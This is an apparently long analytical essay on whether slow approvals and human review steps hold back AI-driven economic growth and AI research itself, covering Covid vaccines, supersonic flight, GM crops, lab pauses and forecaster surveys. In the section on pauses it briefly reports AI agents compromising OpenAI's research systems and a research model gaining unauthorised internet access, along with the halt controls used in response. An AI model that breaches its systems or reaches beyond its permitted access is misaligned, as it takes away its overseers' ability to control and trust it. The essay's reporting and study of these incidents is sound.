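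### How Covid-19 vaccines arrived in under a year

Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop. The mumps vaccine, the fastest before Covid-19, took four. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 340 days from final design to emergency authorisation in the United States.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Final design to first injection in a volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First injection to start of Phase 3 | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
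| Start of Phase 3 to application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Moderna and US government scientists settled on the vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome being published, so faster discovery would have saved almost no time. The two steps between the first injection and the application took 76 percent of the time.

Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Moderna began later trials before finishing the earlier ones, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. Manufacturers produced millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators also shortened the wait for safety data. For emergency authorisation, the FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, rather than the six months or so it wanted for a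 full licence.

The main vaccine trials stayed large, with about 30,000 participants for Moderna and 44,000 for Pfizer. Participants still had to wait three or four weeks between doses, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch Covid-19. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would have removed most of the wait for infections, but regulators did not rely on such trials in 2020, even though thousands of people were dying every day. Russia registered a vaccine in August 2020 before any large trial, and the United States did not follow. So neither an emergency nor a foreign rival persuaded American regulators to give up large trials, the step they considered most important.

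Taxpayers carried much of the financial risk. The US government committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines, knowing that some would probably fail. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government had agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if the vaccine was authorised. A federal law shielded manufacturers from most injury claims, so the people who received the vaccines bore part of the risk of unknown side effects. Doctors identified two rare side effects, heart inflammation and unusual blood clots, only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

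Companies could overlap steps for ordinary drugs too, but they would risk losing money on drugs that fail. About 42 percent of Phase 3 trials fail, so a company that builds a $500 million factory before the results loses $210 million on average if it can't use the factory for anything else. If AI raised the success rate to 90 percent, the average loss would fall to $50 million. Better drug candidates could therefore save time by making it cheaper to start the next step early.

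The fast reviews have been harder to repeat without an emergency, and the FDA has awarded no priority vouchers since May 2026.

### Supersonic flight over the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), the ban followed surveys in which the public complained about noise.

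Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* describes how slowly the ban on supersonic flight over land is ending. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to modernise its supersonic policies. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban by 3 December, but it did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for finishing the repeal rule and a second rule on noise limits. If the agency meets the target, the ban will have lasted about 54 years, including two after Trump ordered its repeal.

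The repeal is slow partly because removing a federal rule requires most of the same steps as making one. The FAA has to publish a proposal, then invite and consider comments, and opponents can then sue. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that environmental groups and noise campaigners were already signalling opposition in the summer.

The proposal replaces the speed limit with a noise limit. The pressure from a sonic boom could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, about one eighteenth of what Concorde produced. Pilots can meet this limit by flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, where the atmosphere can bend the boom upwards before it reaches the ground. Greenberg Traurig points out that this may not be enough for the industry to grow much.

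Few people had a strong reason to fight the US ban on supersonic flight over land. Concorde retired in 2003, and manufacturers had little incentive to design a successor that couldn't fly over the United States at full speed. Passengers rarely campaign for an aircraft that doesn't exist, so the harm from a long ban can be hard to see.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European limits on genetically modified (GM) crops have survived stronger foreign pressure. American farmers began planting these crops widely in 1996. The European Union (EU) approved MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in 1998 and then no other GM crop until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

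The EU has since approved many GM crops for import, but MON 810 is still the only one that European farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, EU law has let each member state ban cultivation on its territory, and more than half have done so.

These limits have cost Europe little. Agriculture accounts for about 1.3 percent of the EU's GDP, and crops for roughly half of that. Even if GM varieties raised crop output by 10 percent, giving them up would cost less than 0.1 percent of GDP. European livestock farmers can also feed their animals imported GM soybeans, which removes one powerful group's reason to fight the rules. A workaround can therefore help a restriction survive while also helping output grow.

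### Why the vaccine rules changed faster

| | Covid-19 vaccines | Supersonic flight over the US | GM crops in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the normal rules | Thousands of deaths a day | Longer journeys for some travellers | Less than 0.1% of GDP |
| People who would lose from a change | Few | Residents under flight paths | Growers and sellers of non-GM food |
| Main fear | The disease | Noise | Harm to health and nature |
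| Foreign pressure | A race for doses | Little until recently | A trade ruling against the EU |
| Result | Authorisation in 11 months | Repeal planned after 54 years | One crop grown in almost 30 years |

The restrictions that lasted were cheap to keep, so they don't show whether a rule could survive if it cost a tenth of GDP. Housing is a better test, because zoning in expensive cities has survived for decades even though it costs would-be residents a great deal. Existing owners benefit from high prices and vote in local elections, while people who want to move in usually can't vote there.

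Slow growth is also less visible than a pandemic. News programmes reported Covid-19 deaths daily, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had come five years sooner. Most people in 2020 feared the virus more than the vaccine, whereas many people today fear AI itself.

Foreign competition probably helps most when a country can see what it is losing. The US government's plan to speed up early drug trials, for example, came as more of that research moved to China and Australia. Officials also loosen some rules without an emergency when they can try the change on a small scale and reverse it, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions.

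On this evidence, very large gains from AI would eventually weaken many rules, but some could easily last another 15 years. The argument that large gains would remove slow procedures is therefore stronger against a permanent ceiling on growth than against a slow start.

### Would AI make agencies faster or only busier?

Governments could also keep their rules and use AI to apply them faster. Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow. He thinks AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and remember, and could make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine.

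The economist James Broughel disagrees, arguing in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that poor incentives hold agencies back more than a lack of information does. Officials often make decisions before the public process begins, so AI might just help them write better justifications. He expects government to become more active but no more effective unless larger reforms accompany the technology.

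His main example is public comment on new federal rules. An agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court. Comments can be useful, and almost all of the 52 government offices in one official survey reported making substantive changes in response to them. Writing a detailed comment used to take a lot of work, which suggested that its author had a stake in the rule and something to say about it. AI can produce expert-sounding comments with almost no effort. Even before generative AI, people fabricated nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet regulations. If officials respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge may stop sending them.

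A rise in applications can cause a similar problem. Suppose they increase from 100 to 1,000 a year, as in the earlier planning office example, but AI also cuts the staff time spent on each from 50 hours to 10. The office's annual workload still doubles, from 5,000 hours to 10,000, so the queue grows.

AI can group a million copies of the same objection so that an official can answer them all at once. It helps less if opponents use AI to produce many different objections that a court might take seriously, or to file more lawsuits that a judge has to decide. Harvard Kennedy School has published an imagined future in which AI legal agents paralyse the courts with appeals. No court has come close to that yet, but filing a case may well become cheap while deciding one is still expensive.

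Caputo accepts that agencies need better incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies, which would give officials a reason to improve. That seems possible, but applicants and opponents can start using AI immediately, while an agency needs a budget and often new legal authority. Agencies may therefore get more work before AI helps them work faster. Changing the rules about who can apply could help more than reading applications faster. US grid operators, for instance, shortened their queues by favouring projects that were ready to build.

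### When the slower path is better

Some procedures prevent losses that GDP doesn't count. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she wanted more evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Quick approval would have raised measured output, since GDP includes the sales of a harmful drug and the medical care for the people it injures.

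The ban on supersonic flight had a similar justification. Suppose a flight across the United States saves 100 passengers two hours each. If they value their time at $100 an hour, they gain $20,000. If the boom disturbs 10 million people who would each pay one cent to avoid it, the harm is $100,000. GDP would include the tickets but not the noise. So the 1973 ban may have been right for loud aircraft, but it also kept out aircraft quiet enough to do no harm, which a noise limit would allow. Reformers can often keep the benefit of a slow rule by regulating the harm directly.

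The same comparison applies to waiting before deploying AI. Suppose AI could raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and a country waits one extra year to make it safer. Output would be about 7 percent lower at every later date than without the wait. If the danger is an accident that would permanently halve output, the wait is worthwhile on output alone only if it lowers the risk by at least about 15 percentage points. A much smaller reduction would justify the wait if the accident could also kill many people. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves write that rules which prevent explosive growth "may well be prudent".

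### US politics after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI was the deciding issue for few voters outside certain local contests, but that the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that would add a new procedural step by requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved before release.

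President Trump could still veto it, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Even the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible on the morning after the election would be 11 short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it anyway, because AI companies are softening their opposition and the defeat may lead him to change advisers.

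The local votes against data centres reflect worries about water, electricity, noise and land use, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In an October poll, 71 percent of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on building new data centres. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data centre capacity, Hashim reports.

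The industry also had less campaign money on its side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter safety rules or oppose the industry's power.

Yet politicians from both parties are willing to speed up other projects. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to change federal reviews of energy and infrastructure projects, though it has not become law (Johansson 2026, *Senate Permitting Bill*). It could therefore become easier to build new power lines but harder to build the data centres that need the electricity.

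## Do human steps slow AI research itself?

AI research needs far fewer outside approvals than a new drug or a power plant. Researchers at an AI company can invent a training method, test it on the company's own computers and use it in the next model without asking a regulator. Most of the approvals they need come from within the company, which can change its rules quickly. Better models also help researchers build later models. AI could therefore improve faster and faster inside a few companies while most of the economy, including hospitals, courts and builders, carries on much as before.

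Experts disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. New data may not settle the question, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Two conditions for research that keeps accelerating

The economist Benjamin Jones applied Baumol's argument to research in 2025. If some research steps are hard to improve, they limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci explain in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

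How much the remaining human tasks limit research depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Bazzichi and colleagues use a research formula modelled on Jones's, in which σ is 1. If AI does half the tasks and becomes 100 times as productive at them, research output rises tenfold, and it can keep rising as AI becomes more productive. At a σ of 0.61, even infinite productivity at tasks that make up half of research spending would only triple output.

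Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses that lower value. He asks under what conditions AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. In his model, AI can improve in capability (the share of research tasks it can do) or in efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

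Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computers to run AI that does the work of 300 more. If AI can do half of the research tasks, the company produces as much research as 315 people would. Making the AI more efficient at those tasks could raise this to 591 at most, because 100 people would still have to do the other half. If the AI instead became able to do more tasks, with no gain in efficiency, output could rise to 400 at most, which the company reaches once AI can do three quarters of the tasks. After that, AI that can do more tasks adds nothing, because the company still has the equivalent of only 400 researchers.

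Ideas in AI research also get harder to find, as they do in other fields. For progress to keep accelerating despite this, two conditions must hold:

*e* / *n* > 1 and *h* / ((1 − σ) · *n*) > 1

Here *e* is how fast efficiency grows, *h* is how fast the share of tasks only people can do shrinks, and *n* is how fast the research effort behind that progress grew. If the human share shrinks too slowly, the second condition fails, and the Baumol effect eventually slows progress no matter how cheap AI becomes.

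Tadepalli estimates *e* at 0.92 a year, *h* at about 1.16 and *n* at 0.86 (all continuously compounded). The first ratio is then 1.07 and the second about 3.5, so both conditions hold, but the first only just. He also drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges that published estimates allow:

| | Human-only tasks shrink fast enough | Human-only tasks shrink too slowly |
|---|---|---|
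| Efficiency improves fast enough | 49% of draws (progress keeps accelerating) | 7% |
| Efficiency improves too slowly | 37% | 7% |

Human-only tasks are too persistent in 14 percent of the draws, and efficiency improves too slowly in 44 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent isn't a probability, because the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary most. One of his sources puts the gain at 9 percent a year, while in another AI becomes more than three times as efficient each year.

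He derives his estimate for human tasks from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, a length that has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and calculates that each doubling lets it take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This leaves out other reasons a task may need a human, which matter more for procedures. AI may still lack the judgement to choose between two experiments or the authority to approve a training run, even if either takes a manager only ten minutes.

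### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has published two accounts of how much research its AI agents do. In the first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person in its research organisation.

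The second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

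The human time saved at a 46 percent success rate depends on how much work each failure requires. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from the beginning, the average task still takes 1.6 hours of human time, and the researcher can complete almost twice as many. If half an hour of help is enough to rescue a failed attempt, the average falls to 16 minutes, and the researcher can complete 11 times as many. Both calculations leave out the time it takes to notice that an attempt has failed.

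The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. According to the September account, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

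OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, though, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

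### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Success on individual tasks doesn't show whether the models are improving faster. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

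Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

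Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The tests also favour work with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it's unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. Still, this is probably the best evidence available, since a model's test scores are a more direct measure of research progress than lines of code or hours of agent time.

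Evidence from Anthropic suggests that slow human steps reduce the gains from AI without cancelling them. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but its models improved only about twice as fast. The two comparisons use different starting periods, but most of the extra code evidently didn't lead to extra progress.

METR's Thomas Kwa draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same code figure. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code is hard to reconcile with that limit. He concludes that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher produces, provided each line of code is as valuable as before. That condition is doubtful, because easier coding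 encourages people to build things they would once have dropped. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise interprets METR as seeing no strong diminishing returns so far. This is evidence that no human step will stop progress soon, but we can infer little from it about steps that would start to matter only at five or ten times the old pace.

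The threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already met it (Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models.

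### Judging which research is worth doing

When AI can propose and run many more experiments, somebody has to choose among them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI can make such choices. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared the models' preferences with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

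Newer models have not done better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and two recent models scored near chance while a third scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the differences between models may be luck, though the gap between models and people is less likely to be luck. Models improved greatly at other work between the two tests, which suggests that higher scores elsewhere don't automatically bring this kind of judgement.

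The experts' labels are opinions, however, and people agree with them only about three-quarters of the time. A model might be marked wrong for choosing the proposal that would turn out better. The test also covers safety research, where success is often harder to measure than in the rest of AI research.

Weak judgement may matter less than it seems. Suppose one proposal in each pair is useful and the other is worthless. Choosing from 100 pairs, people would pick 77 useful experiments and AI would pick 60. A company that let AI choose would lose 22 percent of its useful experiments, which it might accept if people took weeks to decide. It could avoid the choice for cheap experiments by running both. Judgement matters most for large training runs, because a company can afford only a few of them and a wrong choice wastes months.

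Competition could also affect the kinds of research that companies choose. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, AI at first leads companies to combine more distant ideas, which is riskier but brings larger advances. Past a certain level of automation, rivals can replace an innovation so soon that companies may prefer small, safe improvements. Total progress can still speed up if these small improvements come often enough.

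### Pauses and reviews

Companies or governments added some of the human steps in AI research on purpose. OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 shows that the effect of these steps depends on what they restrict. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scores on practice tasks, fell sharply. OpenAI also paused this type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

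On 7 August OpenAI restricted only the Astra class of models, because of their possible hacking ability. It reports that the computing power for Astra fell by a further 59 percent in the following week. But researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A rule that covers one model may therefore slow work on that model much more than it slows the company's research as a whole.

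OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. Even if all research had stopped on those days, a company working at twice its old speed would still have made about 1.86 years of progress in a year.

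Permanent reviews could slow research more than occasional pauses, depending on when they happen. OpenAI now requires a review before its staff can use a model outside research, and another before release. Suppose each new model takes six months to build and helps researchers build the next. A one-month review before staff can use the model stretches the cycle to seven months, which slows progress by 14 percent. If AI cuts the building time to two months, the same review slows progress by a third. A review just before release doesn't lengthen the cycle, because staff can already use the model by then. CSET notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public.

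AI can do some of the checking. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the systems that contain them, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People still have to decide whether to give the order and when to resume, which in September took 11 days.

US government controls have so far applied mostly to the release of models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that calls for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Compliance is formally voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July.

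| Human step | Length | What it mainly delays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in summer | 2 weeks | Some training of models intended for release |
| OpenAI's pause in autumn | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| OpenAI's review before staff use | Not published | Research that would use the new model |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days | Release |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 19 days | Customers' use |

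The withdrawal happened during the year for which METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, so it can't have slowed research much. Repeated or longer withdrawals could have a larger effect, because AI companies pay for computers partly with revenue from customers. They could also widen the gap between the AI that these companies use themselves and the AI that everyone else can buy, so the economy would benefit later even though research had not slowed down.

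Companies could also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). A company that pauses alone risks losing its lead, which probably keeps voluntary pauses short. A law that applied to every developer would remove the risk of falling behind domestic rivals, but not foreign ones.

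### Computing power and the time experiments take

Researchers test most new ideas by training or running models, which takes computers and time. By Amdahl's law, if computing takes six of the ten days an experiment needs, AI that did the human part instantly would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

A company can run more experiments at once by using more computers or by making each experiment smaller. But small experiments may miss important ideas. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that efficiency rose about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 of that gain came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of the model. A researcher who had tested those changes only on small models would have seen much less of the benefit.

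Nobody knows how easily extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of computing power. Tadepalli cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu that range from not at all to quite easily. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it could make lasting acceleration look more likely than it is. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do. Such AI would save computing power, so leaving it out could make his result too pessimistic.

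OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its survey supports this, since researchers said they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power. AI agents also compete with experiments for hardware. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up 62 percent in a month, although some of that rise may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

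METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up. But computing power kept growing throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. In Tadepalli's baseline, better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and computing power accounts for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, that length would double about every 285 days instead of every 131.

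Slow procedures outside the AI companies can still hold back AI research by slowing the growth of computing power. If local bans on data centres and waits for electricity halved that growth rate, the length of tasks AI can do would double about every 180 days. The effect would take time to appear, because data centres already under construction will keep adding computers for a year or more.

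## How much growth do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Most forecasters expect AI to improve greatly by 2030 but think the US economy will grow only slightly faster than it does now. The most detailed evidence is a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

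Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was for AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or even days.

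The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. A respondent could therefore expect the rapid scenario and still forecast little extra growth.

| Group | Average chance of the rapid scenario | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Growth per year, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
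|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are medians. A forecast of 2.5 percent is a little above the roughly 2 percent that most government agencies and private forecasters expect, and it is consistent with Cowen's guess that AI will add half a percentage point. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 10 percent for 2045–2049, but no group's median comes near that. Even the baseline of 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas favour is higher than the median economist's forecast for rapid AI progress.

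The public's figure may be low partly because of the question asked. When Anthropic asked US adults about AI's abilities and use, their answers implied that GDP in 2030 would be about 10 percent higher than without AI.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Two people can forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate these, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts:

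| Source of the spread in growth forecasts for 2025–2029 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects thus contributes about 50 times as much to the spread in forecasts as disagreement about how fast AI will improve. But most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen even in a given scenario.

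Economists' different views on the pace of AI progress explain little of their disagreement about growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Their forecasts imply that rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth compared with the other two scenarios, so raising its chance from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. But when they forecast growth in the rapid scenario, the middle half of the economists ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

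The result depends partly on how the scenarios are defined. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two economists considering it may imagine very different AI. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in similar ways. They also acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry.

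In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared 14 published estimates and concluded the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues).

Published estimates assume very different AI capabilities. Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest, assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. It also assumes that labour costs fall by 27 percent on each automated task, so productivity rises by a total of 0.71 percent over the decade. At the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines take over all work within 20 years, and their model produces growth of about 18 percent a year.

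Several of the low estimates also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Cunningham, studies of Europe from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund use Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the same 23 percent figure.

Expectations of better AI can't explain the whole range of forecasts. If companies automated every task with the same 27 percent saving, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of about 15 percent over ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. That is 20 times his estimate and close to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, but far below 18 percent. Double-digit growth requires either much larger savings on each task or an economy that can keep adding machine workers, which is an assumption about economics.

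The highest number in the comparison, 30 percent growth, is the output of Epoch AI's GATE model with its standard settings, and it isn't quite a forecast either. Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Cunningham compares models that each assume their own pace of AI progress, while Karger and colleagues asked all their respondents about the same three paces. Their findings can both be right. An economist who assumes AI with 2023 capabilities and an engineer who expects full automation disagree mainly about AI, but even if full automation happened, economists would still disagree about how much growth would follow.

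### The reasons economists gave

Economists who expected only modest growth from such powerful technology most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others said that an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could offset some of AI's benefits.

In explaining their GDP forecasts, the economists mostly treated slow procedures as one cause of slow adoption. Karger and colleagues list the six most common themes in these explanations. Adoption and reorganisation lags are one of them, but neither regulation nor infrastructure is a separate theme. One economist nevertheless wrote that power plants and robots had to be built first and that "regulatory hurdles will slow progress down". Others named shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data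 centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some economists expected smaller gains in sectors where human labour is a bottleneck.

This only partly supports the bottleneck argument. A hospital may adopt AI slowly because the law requires a doctor's signature, because its software is old, or because its managers are waiting to see how other hospitals fare. The survey doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how much faster respondents think the economy would grow with quicker approvals. The reminder about regulation may also have led some respondents to mention it.

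The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, for instance because it is unclear whether GDP would include economic activity in space.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well AI would score on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading by June 2025. Experts put the chances of the scores AI achieved at only 21, 25 and 44 percent, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In another study, most biosecurity experts expected AI to reach a certain threshold in 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025.

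Newer forecasts may also be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. If the record doubled about every 131 days, as METR's main measure has since 2023, it would reach eight hours in the first half of 2027.

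The respondents expected much broader abilities to arrive far later. Assuming that AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median superforecaster dated this to 2047 and the median expert to 2050.

Forecasts don't always err in one direction, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when various people expect AI to match human abilities in general. Only one of them moved their forecast earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

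Parts of the survey's slow scenario already look dated. In it, AI in 2030 can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents could already carry out some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The scenarios also cover robots, so progress in research alone doesn't rule out the slow one. If the economists did rule it out and kept the relative odds of the other two, their expected growth for 2025–2029 would rise from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent. If they were certain of rapid progress, it would rise to 3.3 percent.

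A separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), provides some evidence for this. In February 2026 it considered rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but Karger and colleagues found that its economic forecasts differed little from the survey's. The survey's growth figures could therefore still hold if AI's abilities surprise forecasters again, as long as respondents are right about how such AI would affect the economy. Nobody has a track record of predicting those effects, because no economy has yet had AI that surpasses people at most tasks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to events decades away.

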